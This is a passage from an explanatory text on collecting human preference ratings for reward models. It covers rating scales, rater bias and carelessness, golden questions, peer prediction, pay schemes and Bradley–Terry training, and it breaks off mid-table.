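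Finer detail often gets lost later as well. Liu and colleagues point out that Meta's Llama 3 team asked raters to choose among four strengths of preference, from "marginally better" to "significantly better", then merged the top two and discarded the rest.

The weakness of these experiments is that no person labelled anything. The researchers generated the labels to satisfy their own assumption that raters report without bias, so the results show how much finer labels can help if that assumption holds, but don't test whether it does.

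### How people use a scale

One reason to doubt it is that the strength of a preference is different from the share of people who hold it. Suppose summaries A and B are identical except that B has a spelling mistake. Every rater would choose A, so the preference probability is 1. But every rater would call A only "slightly better", so the labels average 0.75.

Liu and colleagues suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the first output. This gives the label an exact meaning, but raters then have to predict other people's opinions instead of giving their own. That may not be an improvement. A single spelling mistake is a small fault, even if everybody notices it and prefers the output without it. A reward model that treats the mistake as small is probably more useful than one that has only learned how many people prefer the corrected output.

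Some raters also avoid the ends of a scale. Suppose the preference probability is 0.9, and unbiased raters would answer "better" 60% of the time and "slightly better" 40% of the time. If they all answer "slightly better" instead, every label is 0.75. The reward model still ranks the two outputs correctly, but under the Bradley–Terry model the difference in their scores falls by half, from $\ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2$ to $\ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.1$.

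Another problem with grades is that one rater's 3 can be another's 4. In the painting study, the experts' average grades ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a scale from 1 to 5, even though they could look at reference paintings for each grade while they worked. Some of that range may come from differences in the paintings, because experts in landscapes, figures and flower-and-bird paintings graded different works. Suppose a rater who averages 2.30 gives summary A a 3, and a rater who averages 3.65 gives summary B a 4. B has the higher grade, but A is 0.70 above its rater's average and B is only 0.35 above. If the two raters usually see work of similar quality, A is probably the better summary.

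Choices avoid this problem because the same person judges both outputs at the same time. Zhao and colleagues measured agreement among the experts' rankings using Kendall's W, which is 0 for no agreement and 1 for identical rankings. It was 0.795 for rankings built from choices and 0.697 for rankings built from grades. The experts made many more choices than grades, which could have explained this gap, but the researchers report that the difference remained when they equalised the number of judgments. However, the experts always graded first, so they already knew the paintings when they compared them.

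A rater's standards can also drift. After a week of poor summaries, an average one may start to look good, and a 5 in June may go to a worse summary than a 5 in March. Drift affects both outputs in a pair about equally, so it distorts choices between them less than it distorts grades. Zhao and colleagues showed each expert 30 pairs twice, and the experts repeated their first answer between 78% and 93% of the time. But the repeats could come after as few as ten other pairs, so this tests only short-term consistency. To detect drift over months, a developer has to keep a fixed set of outputs and have raters grade them again at intervals.

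Enough bias can cancel the advantage of a finer scale. Suppose that for the earlier pair, with a preference probability of 0.6, biased five-level labels average 0.65 with the same variance of 0.015 as before. With $n$ labels, the expected squared error is $0.015/n + 0.05^2$, compared with $0.24/n$ for unbiased binary labels. The two are equal at 90 labels, and below that the five-level labels have the lower error. Since developers rarely collect 90 labels for one pair, the biased finer scale looks better.

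But a reward model learns from thousands of pairs, so random errors largely cancel while a consistent bias remains. The direction of that bias matters. If raters merely avoid the extremes, the outputs stay in the right order, and a developer can estimate from the data how large a gap each label represents. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this with seven-level labels in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, and shifting every label by one level barely changed their reward model's accuracy. This correction doesn't work if raters comparing two summaries overstate their preference whenever they prefer the longer one, because the bias then depends on what is in the summaries.

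### Split opinion and how to pool grades

*Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what a binary scale can miss. Suppose 60% of people approve of a policy on abortion and 60% approve of one on traffic. The two policies look the same on a yes-or-no scale, but on a finer scale most answers about abortion might be at the two extremes and most answers about traffic near the middle.

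If 60% of a school board approves a summary, nearly all the members could be lukewarm about it, or they could be sharply split. Grades show the difference only if the developer keeps each one and not just the average, because ten 3s have the same average as five 1s and five 5s.

Kagrecha and colleagues also tested whether averaging is the best way to pool grades. They had 39 people in Thailand use an 11-point scale to answer 1,020 questions about social attitudes, such as how comfortable they feel discussing politics with relatives of other generations. They then tried to predict the spread of answers in one half of the group from the answers of a few people in the other half. The simple method moved the spread among those few people towards the typical spread for all questions. The alternative was a small neural network that had learned from other questions how each person's answers related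 to everyone else's.

With binary answers, the network needed about 17 people to match what averaging achieved with 18. With five-point answers it needed about 10, or 44% fewer than averaging, and with 11-point answers it needed 54% fewer.

This happens because averaging ignores part of each answer. To estimate how many people would give a summary 2 or less out of 5, averaging counts the raters who did, so it treats a 3 and a 5 alike. But a 5 from someone who is usually harsh suggests that very few people would give the summary 2 or less, and the network can learn to use that. Binary answers don't contain this extra detail.

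The saving is smaller once one counts the ratings needed to train the network. Kagrecha and colleagues work through a case with 10,000 items and 20 five-point ratings of each, or 200,000 ratings in total. They assume that the network needs 14 raters per item instead of 20, plus 20 extra ratings on each of 1,000 training items. That comes to 160,000 ratings, a saving of 20%. The method also works best if the same people rate everything, and results on social attitudes may not carry over to AI outputs. A developer with one or two ratings per summary has little to pool, and would do better to start by correcting for each rater's average.

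### When grades and choices conflict

Raters often do not choose the answer they grade higher. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected grades from 1 to 7 and choices for the same 500 pairs of answers, and the grades and choices disagreed on about 60% of pairs.

The headline figure makes the conflict look worse than it was. In 45% of pairs, one scale gave a tie and the other didn't, which is a mild disagreement. Both scales gave a winner in 41.5% of pairs, and the winners differed in about a third of these (14.2% of all pairs). Random error could explain that much, because if each scale independently identifies the better answer 78% of the time, their winners will differ $2 \times 0.78 \times 0.22 = 34\%$ of the time. The winners also tended to differ when the answers' grades were close, where we would expect random error to matter most.

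The graders and the choosers were also different people, 13 in each group, although Zhao and colleagues describe them as the same. Different tastes could therefore explain some of the conflict. But Bansal and colleagues also had a single language model, GPT-3.5, do both tasks. When its grades and its choices each picked a winner, they disagreed 38% of the time. That model is now very old, and GPT-4 was somewhat more consistent overall in a small test. It would be more useful to know how often one person's grades contradict her own choices. Zhao and colleagues had the same experts do both tasks, but mainly compared how well the experts agreed with each other.

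Some of the conflict probably comes from what raters pay attention to. In one case that Bansal and colleagues examined, people choosing between two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull. People who graded each answer separately marked the dense one down heavily for not following the instructions. Seeing two answers together may draw raters' attention to how they differ, even if that difference is not what matters most.

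Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested this idea on model judges. They took pairs of answers where a judge already preferred one, then rewrote the other to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judge switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases when choosing between the two, but in only 9% when grading each separately. In another test, they wrote pairs of answers that followed formatting instructions equally well. The judges gave both answers the same grade 85% to 93% of the time, but declared a tie only 2% to 7% of the time when asked to choose between them.

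This is a serious argument against relying only on choices, but it has limits. The four judges were open models from 2024, and people may behave differently. A judge that gives nearly every output the same grade will also rarely change its grades, so some of their apparent robustness may reflect a failure to distinguish between outputs. Grades also don't protect human raters from being swayed by an assertive tone. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, grades from 1 to 5 rose with assertiveness.

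The conflict can affect which training method seems best. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on grades from GPT-3.5 and another on its choices, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers from a language model. When people compared the picked answers with those of a stronger model, the choice-trained reward model raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the grade-trained one by 5.3. When people graded the answers instead, the gains were 4.3 points for the choice-trained model and 5.0 for the grade-trained one. That 0.7-point difference is too small to mean anything with 553 test requests, so the choice-trained model led only when people judged by choosing. A developer who trains on choices should therefore check the results with grades as well.

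### The case for a coarse scale

The usual arguments for a coarse scale are that it is faster, that raters agree more and that it doesn't suggest more precision than the ratings have. The time saved depends on the output. Chatbot users will click a thumbs up far more readily than they will think about a grade from 1 to 7, and the extra thought could take longer than watching a two-second video clip. But if a rater spends ten minutes reading two summaries, choosing among five answers instead of two probably adds only a few seconds.

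Raw agreement between raters overstates the advantage of a coarse scale, because it rises as levels are removed even if the ratings get no better. Two people who pick answers at random will agree half the time on a two-level scale and one time in seven on a seven-level scale. A coarse scale can also turn a small difference of opinion into a complete disagreement, as when METR's maintainers rejected changes that they considered nearly ready to merge.

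False precision is a real problem. On the seven-point scale that Bansal and colleagues used, one person's grade differed from the average of three other people's by about 1.1 points. Around 80% of grades were also above 4, so in practice raters mostly used three of the seven levels. Suppose one model's summaries average 5.4 and another's average 5.2, with 50 grades for each. If individual grades have a standard deviation of 1.3, the standard error of the difference is

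$$\sqrt{\frac{1.3^2}{50} + \frac{1.3^2}{50}} = 0.26$$

This is larger than the difference, so the developer has no good reason to prefer the first model. A finer scale of 1 to 100 would make the averages look more exact without fixing this problem.

### Which scale to use

A good-or-bad label suits decisions with two outcomes, such as whether a step in a proof is correct or whether a summary is safe to send to a school board. It also suits quick feedback from users. The developer should write down the standard for "good" and raise it if nearly every output passes.

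For training a reward model on several outputs for the same request, a sensible default is a choice with three to five levels, including "about the same". The developer should keep the ties. Little evidence supports using more levels. If the outputs differ a lot in tone or length, it is worth having raters grade some of them separately to see whether the order changes.

Grades work better when the developer wants to compare performance across different requests or over several months, or when raters may be divided. Raters then need example outputs for each grade, and the developer needs to correct for strict and lenient raters and look at the full distribution of grades.

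A developer who needs both a reliable order and an absolute standard can combine choices with a small number of grades. Zhao and colleagues used the paintings whose grades the experts agreed on most as fixed points, and placed the other paintings around them according to the experts' choices. Two statistical methods then gave nearly the same scores, but without the fixed points their scores diverged. An education statistician could similarly grade ten summaries of the tutoring paper against the paper itself. The statistician could then reject any new summaries that mislead, and school board members could compare the rest with those ten, using five levels from "worse" to "better".

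## Checking and paying raters

Suppose 69% of careful raters prefer summary A of the tutoring trial to summary B, and one rater picks B. She may have clicked without reading, or she may agree with the 31% of careful raters who prefer B, and her label would be the same either way. When people label photographs of buses, a developer can count a rater's mistakes, but a preference has no right answer to compare it with. The developer can therefore detect carelessness only by looking for patterns across many of a rater's labels.

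Judging raters by how well the trained model performs doesn't work well either. Developers mix labels from many raters, and often add labels from AI systems, so they can't tell from a disappointing model whose labels were careless.

### A model of carelessness

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, describe a rater's carelessness with one number. Rater care, $\eta$, is the share of items that she judges attentively. On the rest she flips a coin. If careful raters prefer A with probability $p$, she picks A with probability

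$$\eta p + \frac{1-\eta}{2}$$

For the pair above, a rater with $\eta = 0.95$ picks A 68% of the time and a rater with $\eta = 0.80$ picks it 65% of the time. The coin flips shrink the score differences that a reward model learns, but a gap of three percentage points is weak evidence that a rater is careless.

The model makes two simplifying assumptions that matter later. The first is that a rater takes equal care with every item, although most people skim long documents more than short ones. The second is that careless ratings are random, although a hurried rater may use a shortcut such as picking the longer answer.

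### Expert re-rating

The traditional check is to have an expert rate a sample of the same items and count how often the two agree. Under the model, the probability of agreement is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{c\,\eta}{2}$$

Here $c$ measures how clear-cut the items are and how far the expert and the raters share preferences. If the expert picks A with probability $p_e$, then $c$ for a single pair is $4(p - \tfrac{1}{2})(p_e - \tfrac{1}{2})$. The formula uses the average over all pairs. For a single pair, $c$ is close to 1 if the expert and nearly all careful raters favour the same output, 0 if either is evenly split, and negative if the expert and the raters lean opposite ways. For $p = 0.69$ and $p_e = 0.9$, it is $4 \times 0.19 \times 0.4 = 0.30$.

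With $c = 0.3$, a perfectly attentive rater agrees with the expert only 65% of the time, and someone who flips a coin for every item agrees 50% of the time. Differences in care can therefore change the agreement rate by at most 15 percentage points. A rater with $\eta = 0.95$ agrees 64.25% of the time, and one with $\eta = 0.80$ agrees 62% of the time.

Suppose the developer wants to tell these two raters apart and accepts a 5% chance of error in each direction. If their agreement rates are $a_1$ and $a_0$, the normal approximation gives the number of checks as

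$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\left(\sqrt{a_1(1-a_1)} + \sqrt{a_0(1-a_0)}\right)}{a_1 - a_0}\right)^2$$

For 64.25% and 62%, that is about 5,000 checks for each rater.

Liu, Wang and colleagues also calculated how many checks an expert would need in the best case. They estimated the preference probability for each pair in four preference datasets, then calculated a lower bound on the errors of any test, even one that used those probabilities. For three of the datasets, reducing the errors to a reasonable level took 100 to 500 checks per rater. The fourth, from the company Skywork, needed far fewer because most of its pairs had a clear winner. Real checks would need larger samples because a real expert doesn't know the preference probabilities.

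Even at the optimistic figure, checking defeats the purpose of hiring cheaper raters. Suppose a rater labels 1,000 pairs a week and an expert charges three times as much per pair. Having the expert check 300 pairs a week costs as much as 900 more ordinary labels, which nearly doubles the bill. The developer could have spent that money on expert ratings instead, but someone would then have to check the expert, as Liu, Wang and colleagues point out.

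A developer can spread the checks over several months if a rater's care is fairly steady. But a careless rater then keeps working for months before anyone finds out.

### Repeated items

A cheaper check on care is to repeat some of a rater's items. She acts as her own expert, so it doesn't matter whether her tastes are unusual. Liu, Wang and colleagues give the probability of a repeated answer as

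$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\eta(1-\delta)}{2}$$

where $\delta$ stands for a careful rater's own inconsistency. If she was attentive the first time, she changes her answer with probability $\delta/2$. With $\delta = 0.1$, a rater with $\eta = 0.95$ repeats herself 92.75% of the time and a rater with $\eta = 0.80$ does so 86% of the time. Telling them apart takes about 220 repeats instead of 5,000 expert checks, and the developer would pass anyone who repeated at least 198 of the 220 answers.

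The formula may understate how well the method works. It assumes that the second answer is a fair test of the first, but a careless rater may be careless both times. If she decides separately each time whether to pay attention, a match is informative only when both answers were careful, so $\eta^2$ replaces $\eta$ in the formula. The two raters' match rates then differ more, and about 95 repeats are enough.

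The value of $\delta$ is a larger worry. Liu, Wang and colleagues set it to 0.02 in their main simulations of payment schemes, which means that an attentive rater changes her mind on one pair in a hundred. The painting specialists in the study by Zhao and colleagues repeated 78% to 93% of their choices. If they were fully attentive, $\delta$ was between 0.14 and 0.44. With $\delta = 0.4$, the developer needs about 960 repeats.

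Guessing $\delta$ wrongly can also make the developer judge raters unfairly. If the developer assumes 0.1 and the true value is 0.2, a rater with $\eta = 0.95$ will repeat 88% of her answers, and the developer will estimate her care at only 0.84. Repeats can't separate carelessness from honest indecision, because both make her change her answer.

Liu, Wang and colleagues argue that the method doesn't depend on how evenly a population splits. That holds if people have firm but different tastes. If a 69 to 31 split instead comes from a mild preference that everyone shares, even careful raters change their answers so often that $\delta = 0.86$. Comparing a rater's answers to repeated items then works no better than comparing her answers with another careful rater's. Repeated items are therefore most useful for pairs on which each person has a settled opinion.

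### Consistent and careless

The more basic problem is that a rater can be consistent without reading anything. Suppose she always picks the longer summary. She gives the same answer every time a pair is repeated, so the formula with $\delta = 0.1$ puts her care at $1/0.9 = 1.11$, above the maximum of 1. Showing the second copy in the opposite order catches raters who always pick the first output, but not those who pick by length.

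An implausibly high consistency score could be a warning, but it isn't proof of a problem, because some careful raters have firm opinions or remember their earlier ratings. If developers pay for consistency, they give every rater a reason to adopt a simple rule or keep notes.

Expert re-rating can miss this shortcut too. With $c = 0.3$, a perfectly attentive rater agrees with the expert 65% of the time. If the expert prefers the longer summary for 65% of pairs, a rater who only looks at length will agree just as often. To tell these raters apart, the developer needs items on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

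### Golden questions

A golden question is an item with a near-certain answer that the developer mixes into a rater's ordinary work without telling her which one it is. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, derive two requirements from their model of raters. The answer must be nearly certain, because an item that splits careful people evenly can't distinguish a careful rater from one who guesses. The question must also look like the rest of the work, because raters who can spot golden questions can answer those carefully and guess on the others.

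Golden questions need fewer checks than the other methods because the answers are so predictable. If careful raters give the right answer 99% of the time, then:

| Check | Agreement if $\eta = 0.95$ | Agreement if $\eta = 0.80$ | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert re-rating, $c = 0.3$ | 64.25% | 62% | About 5,000 |
| Repeated items, $\delta = 0.4$ | 78.5% | 74% | About 960 |
| Repeated items, $\delta = 0.1$ | 92.75% | 86% | About 220 |
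| Golden questions, 99% certain | 96.55% | 89.2% | About 120 |

To find questions for checking raters, Liu, Cai and colleagues use an existing reward model to pick the pairs whose winner it predicts with the most confidence. They tested this on six preference datasets. In most of them, the model's prediction matched the recorded label for over 90% of the pairs in its most confident tenth.

That is good enough for a shortlist but not for deciding pay. If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, a perfectly attentive rater scores 95% and appears to have a care of 0.90. Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest having human experts filter the shortlist, which seems necessary. The experts should also balance the set so that the longer answer is right about half the time. A rater who only looks at length then scores about 50%, the same as guessing.

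Raters can easily defeat a small set of questions by comparing notes to work out which ones keep coming up. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend using from a few tens of questions up to about a hundred. Regularly replacing some of them should also help.

Golden questions test raters' attention but measure little of their ability. The attentive raters in the study by Hosking and colleagues still missed most factual errors. For the tutoring trial, a summary of the wrong paper would make a good golden question, but a summary that omits the three schools would not, because most careful raters would miss the omission. Golden questions therefore can't cover this flaw, which matters most to the school board.

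### Paying for care

A developer can also use these checks to decide how much to pay raters. Liu, Wang and colleagues analyse this with a principal–agent model, the standard economic model of someone who pays for work they can't observe. The developer announces a payment scheme, and the rater chooses how much care to take. More care takes more effort, and her pay depends on $n$ checks. They compare this with the ideal case, in which the developer can see $\eta$ directly.

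With a pass-or-fail bonus, the developer falls short of that ideal by an amount of order $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$. If pay rises in proportion to the share of checks passed, the shortfall is of order $1/n$, and no scheme can improve on that order. Increasing the number of checks from 100 to 400 cuts the shortfall to a quarter of its size under proportional pay, but only to about 44% under a bonus.

The shortfall exists because most people dislike risk. A careful rater can still fail a noisy check, so the developer has to offer higher average pay to make the job worth taking. The extra cost is roughly proportional to the variance of her pay. Under proportional pay, that variance shrinks as $1/n$, like the variance of any average.

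A bonus does worse because the rater adjusts her effort in response to it. With 220 repeated items and a pass mark of about 90%, a rater with $\eta = 0.95$ passes 95% of the time. With 880 items and the same mark, the test is more accurate, and she would pass 99.95% of the time. But then she has little reason to be so careful, since she could save effort by letting $\eta$ fall to about 0.92 and still pass 95% of the time.

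In general, the rater reduces her care until a little more effort would raise her chance of the bonus by just enough to be worth it. That happens at a distance of order $\sqrt{\log n / n}$ above the pass mark, where her chance of failing is of order $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$, which gives the formula.

The result changes if raters can choose from only a few levels of effort. Suppose a rater can only work at $\eta = 0.95$ or $\eta = 0.80$. She can't ease off slightly, so a pass mark between the two levels separates them more reliably as the number of checks grows, and a careful rater's risk of failing falls exponentially. Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2023) proved that a pass-or-fail bonus is then the best kind of scheme. Continuous effort seems more realistic for rating summaries, because a person can usually read a little faster or slower. A few levels might suit a job where the rater's main choice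 is whether to open the source document.

A weaker check also makes pay vary more by chance. Suppose a rater values the extra effort of working at 0.95 instead of 0.80 at £10 a week. With repeated items and $\delta = 0.1$, that effort raises her agreement by 6.75 percentage points, so pay has to rise by about £1.50 per point to compensate her. With expert re-rating and $c = 0.3$, it raises agreement by only 2.25 points, so pay has to rise by about £4.40 per point. With 100 checks a week, chance alone would move her pay by about £4 in a typical week under the first scheme and £21 under the second. Few people would want their pay to vary by £21 a week when the extra effort is worth only £10.

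These results describe how the shortfall changes with $n$ but don't give its size for a given workforce. They also depend on the raters' dislike of risk. If raters cared only about their average pay, proportional pay would match the ideal with any number of checks. Liu, Cai and colleagues also see an advantage in the bonus, because the developer can predict from the pass mark roughly how much care raters will take. The comparison of the two schemes rests on proofs and simulations, so a test of both with real raters would be useful.

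### A test on Prolific

Liu, Cai and colleagues ran an experiment with a bonus for 90 raters, recruited on Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. Each rater saw nine pairs of answers from a safety dataset and chose the safer answer in each pair. Two of the nine pairs were golden questions. The raters knew they would get a bonus, worth half of their base payment, only if they passed an attention check that looked similar to the other questions.

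For 45 of the raters, the golden questions were ordinary pairs with a near-certain answer. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added sentence that told them which response to select, a common kind of attention check in surveys. The seven remaining pairs also had fairly clear answers, so the researchers could measure accuracy on them:

| Type of check | Passed both | Failed at least one | Gap |
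|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking golden questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Questions with an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

In both groups, raters who passed did better on the other questions than those who failed. The gap was wider for the ordinary-looking questions, which fits the requirement that golden questions blend in. But the evidence for that difference is weak. The two gaps differed by 4.1 points, and if 30 of the 45 raters in each group passed, chance on the seven questions alone would give that difference a standard error of about 6 points.

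Two golden questions are also too few to judge one rater reliably. A rater who flips a coin for both passes a quarter of the time, and a rater with $\eta = 0.80$ passes about 81% of the time. If the correct answers to the seven other pairs were certain, the 81.1% accuracy of the raters who failed would correspond to an average care of about 0.62. They answered most items carefully, so discarding all of their labels would waste a lot of good work.

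The experiment shows that golden questions can help sort raters. It can't show that the bonus made anyone more careful, because everyone could earn it. To test that, the researchers would need a group with the same questions and no bonus.

### Raters who ask a language model

A rater can also avoid the work by pasting both summaries into a chatbot and copying its choice. The developer then pays a human rater for a chatbot's output. If many raters use the same chatbot, its mistakes become systematic errors in the ratings.

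Most of the evidence on how often online workers use language models comes from written answers. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free text from online workers, 44 had seen language-model use in their data. The share was 60% among those with over five years of experience, which suggests that newer researchers may miss some cases. Nine of the 155 respondents admitted using generative AI to fill in parts of the survey.

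Those figures count researchers who noticed the problem. For the share of workers who use language models, Velutharambath and colleagues cite a survey in which 34% of participants on Prolific said they used them for open-ended questions, and a 2023 estimate by Veselovsky and colleagues of 30% to 40% for writing tasks. The rate could be lower when workers choose between two outputs, because choosing one takes less effort than writing a paragraph. It could also be higher, because copying a model's choice leaves little trace.

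Researchers who noticed language-model use in written answers most often cited an AI-like style and unusually fast completion (64% each). When raters only click on the output they prefer, there is no writing style to check. Of these signs, only timing remains, and a rater can avoid detection by waiting before answering. The most common precautions were warnings and attention checks, though Velutharambath and colleagues note that a warning may give people the idea of using a model. Some researchers also disabled copying and pasting, but a rater can get around that with a screenshot.

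Copying also defeats the checks described so far. A good language model will answer most golden questions correctly, especially if a reward model selected them, and will usually give the same answer twice. Expert re-rating may not help either. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, found that, in a dataset of preferences between AI answers, GPT-4's labels initially shared more information with human labels than two experts' labels shared with each other. A rater who copied GPT-4 could therefore look better than an honest expert.

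### Scoring raters against one another

Peer prediction scores raters without experts or known answers by comparing each rater's answers with those of other raters. Better versions give credit when two raters agree on the same item and subtract credit when their answers to different items match, because counting agreement alone would give perfect scores to raters who all click A every time.

Suppose 90% of careful raters prefer A on half of the pairs and 10% prefer it on the other half. Suppose also that the longer output is A half of the time. Two raters who work in the same way would get these scores:

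| How both raters answer | Match on the same item | Match on different items | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carefully | 82% | 50% | 0.32 |
| By coin flip | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Always A | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Always the longer output | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

The method deals well with raters who answer at random or always give the same answer. But two raters who judge only by length score higher than two careful ones. If everyone else is careful and length is unrelated to quality, a rater who judges by length scores 0, so she has a reason to be careful. If the others judge by length, her best response is to do the same. Raters don't need to conspire for this to happen, because a shared habit is enough.

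*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) proved that this problem is unavoidable. Its main example is students who grade each other's essays and can see length, formatting and grammatical errors at a glance. When raters share such easy cues, no scheme that relies only on their reports and works without prior knowledge of the raters can guarantee that honest effort brings everybody the highest reward.

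Raters can also agree by copying a chatbot's answers. To correct for this, Zhang and colleagues propose that the developer label the items with a language model and compare raters only within groups of items that got the same label. Among items the model labelled A, raters who copied it will nearly always say A, so they match on different items as often as on the same item and score close to 0. Careful raters still agree for reasons the model's label doesn't capture, so they keep a positive score.

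To test this, Zhang and colleagues took real labels and replaced some raters with simulated cheats. Some copied GPT-4, some answered at random and some mostly gave the most common label. On the preference dataset, with 10,461 comparisons, the new method scored an honest rater above a cheat 85% of the time, compared with 65% to 70% for the four other methods. The advantage was much smaller on three datasets about offensive comments, where the new method's rate was 85% to 94% and the best alternative was at most two percentage points behind.

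The simulation favoured the method because the developer and the cheats used the same model, and the method works less well when they use different ones. The simulation also assumed that cheats copy without thinking. A rater who blends her own view with the chatbot's is harder to detect. The models tested are now old, and if newer ones predict people's choices better, an honest rater will add less beyond the model's label, so her score will be closer to a cheat's. In any case, a 15% chance of ranking an honest rater below a cheat is too high to justify withholding pay on this score alone.

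### Why spot checks do better

A developer who has a trusted expert for some items can use a simpler method, spot checks. The expert rates each item with a fixed probability, and the rater gets a bonus for agreeing. If the expert doesn't rate the item, the rater gets flat pay. Gao and colleagues compared spot checks alone with a combination of spot checks and peer prediction, which uses more information. For every suitable peer-prediction method they knew of, spot checks alone needed fewer expert ratings to make honest effort the rater's best choice.

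The table above helps to explain why. Suppose that a rater values the effort of reading a pair carefully at £1, and that she earns £10 if an expert who judges like a careful rater checks the item and agrees with her. Careful reading raises her chance of agreement from 50% to 82%, which adds £3.20 to her expected earnings on each checked item. It is therefore worth the effort if the expert checks at least about 31% of items.

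If the developer replaces the flat pay on unchecked items with £10 times the peer-prediction score, a rater expects £3.20 on an unchecked item when everyone is careful, but £5 when everyone picks the longer output. The expert then has to check 56% of items to outweigh both the reward for the shortcut and the effort of reading. Flat pay is better because it doesn't reward raters for coordinating.

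Spot checks also make honest effort a rater's best choice whatever the other raters do, even if they aren't reading the summaries. Gao and colleagues report that a system of this kind worked well over three years in a large class where students graded each other.

Expert checks can motivate a rater even when there are fewer than the 5,000 needed to tell two raters apart. If careful reading raises her expected pay by more than enough to make up for the effort, she has a reason to read carefully, even if the results never prove whether she did. Raising the bonus from £10 to £20 reduces the share of items the expert needs to check to 16%. Raters' dislike of risk limits this approach, because a few large bonuses make their pay less predictable.

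### Setting up the checks

For quick ratings, golden questions are the best routine check of an individual. If golden questions make up 4% of her work, a rater who labels 1,000 pairs a week will answer 120 of them in three weeks. A few repeated items, with the order of the outputs swapped, are also worth adding, but developers shouldn't tie pay to them. Where language models could do the rating, developers should also compare raters' answers with those of several popular models.

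Even a good test flags some careful raters. Suppose 180 of 200 raters are careful, with a care of 0.95, and the other 20 are careless, with a care of 0.80. A test with a 5% error rate in each direction will flag 19 of the careless raters and nine of the careful ones, so about a third of those flagged are careful. A failed check should therefore lead to a conversation and a second round of checks. The rater may have misunderstood the instructions, in which case others probably have too.

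Golden questions take up too much time when ratings are slow. A rater who spends ten minutes on each pair of tutoring summaries rates about 240 pairs in a 40-hour week, so 120 golden questions would use up half her week. If each rating takes an hour, those questions would take three weeks. For slow ratings, it makes more sense to hire a few people the developer knows, pay them by the hour so that they earn nothing extra by hurrying, and base a modest bonus on spot checks.

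Expert time is usually better spent checking the raters as a group than checking each one. If an education statistician re-rates 500 pairs spread across all the raters, she can estimate how often they agree with her to within about four percentage points. More usefully, the pairs where most raters disagreed with her can reveal flaws that even attentive raters miss.

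## Training a reward model on overall ratings

A reward model usually starts as an ordinary language model. The developer replaces its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number, then trains the whole network until the numbers fit the raters' choices. For the tutoring summaries, the model takes the request, the paper and one summary as input and outputs a score for that summary.

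The training data are a long list of comparisons, each with a chosen output and a rejected one. For each comparison, the developer computes a loss, which training tries to make as small as possible:

$$L = -\ln \sigma(s_w - s_l)$$

Here $s_w$ is the score of the output the rater chose, $s_l$ is the score of the one she rejected, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula. $\sigma(s_w - s_l)$ is the probability of her choice under the current scores. The logarithm lets the developer add up losses instead of multiplying thousands of probabilities, and the minus sign makes the loss fall as the choice becomes more probable. Minimising the total loss means finding the scores that make the raters' choices most probable, which statisticians call maximum likelihood.

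Suppose 69 of 100 raters choose summary A over summary B. If the reward model scores A 0.8 higher than B, each vote for A has a loss of 0.37 and each vote for B a loss of 1.17, an average of 0.62. A difference of 0 gives an average of 0.69 and a difference of 2 gives 0.75, so training settles on a difference near 0.8. Most real pairs have only one vote, but the network scores every summary with the same parameters, so it has to learn patterns that hold across many pairs.

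### Testing it

The first test of a reward model is how often it scores the output the rater chose above the other one, on pairs left out of training. For summaries, it is best to hold out whole papers, because otherwise the same summary can appear in both training and test pairs. A perfect score is rarely possible because raters disagree. If every pair split careful raters 69 to 31, the best possible reward model would match only 69% of individual votes.

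The choice of training comparisons strongly affects a reward model's accuracy. For *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) paired short stories from a Reddit forum and treated the one with more votes as preferred. Because older stories have had longer to collect votes, they kept only pairs in which the newer story won. They also removed stories with few votes, dropped pairs with similar vote counts and balanced the lengths, which left 43,827 training pairs. The same small model did worse when they trained it on two larger, less filtered sets, levelling off at 65% accuracy with 395,000 pairs and 70% with 1.03 million.

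The second test uses new kinds of output, because the policy will soon write things that differ from the training data. The best reward model in *LitBench* was right on 78% of held-out pairs, all written by people. Fein and colleagues then had language models write 64 new stories for each of 40 prompts, and asked 46 people to compare the story the reward model scored highest with the one it scored lowest. They chose the highest-scoring story 57% of the time and the lowest-scoring one 41% of the time. The 78% and 57% figures aren't strictly comparable, since individual votes are noisier than vote totals, but if the scores track quality well, people should find it fairly easy to tell the best of 64 stories from the worst.

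### Adding the strength of a preference

The loss above does not account for how strongly a rater preferred the winner. Developers have tried requiring a larger score gap for stronger preferences, multiplying the loss so that strong preferences count for more, and treating "significantly better" as a preference probability of, say, 0.95. In each case they have to choose the numbers by hand.

Afsharrad and colleagues learn them from the data instead, using a standard method called ordinal regression. They place thresholds $\zeta$ along the range of possible score gaps, and each band between two thresholds corresponds to one answer. If $\Delta = s_A - s_B$, the probability that a rater gives answer $k$ is

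$$P(k) = \sigma(\zeta_{\text{upper}} - \Delta) - \sigma(\zeta_{\text{lower}} - \Delta)$$

where the two thresholds are the edges of that answer's band. The loss is again minus the logarithm of the probability of the answer the rater gave.

Take a five-level scale with thresholds at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and a score gap of 0.8 in favour of A. The formula gives these probabilities:

| Rater's answer about A | Band of score gaps | Probability | Loss |
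|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | Below −1.5 | 9% | 2.40 |
| Slightly worse | −1.5 to −0.5 | 12% | 2.10 |
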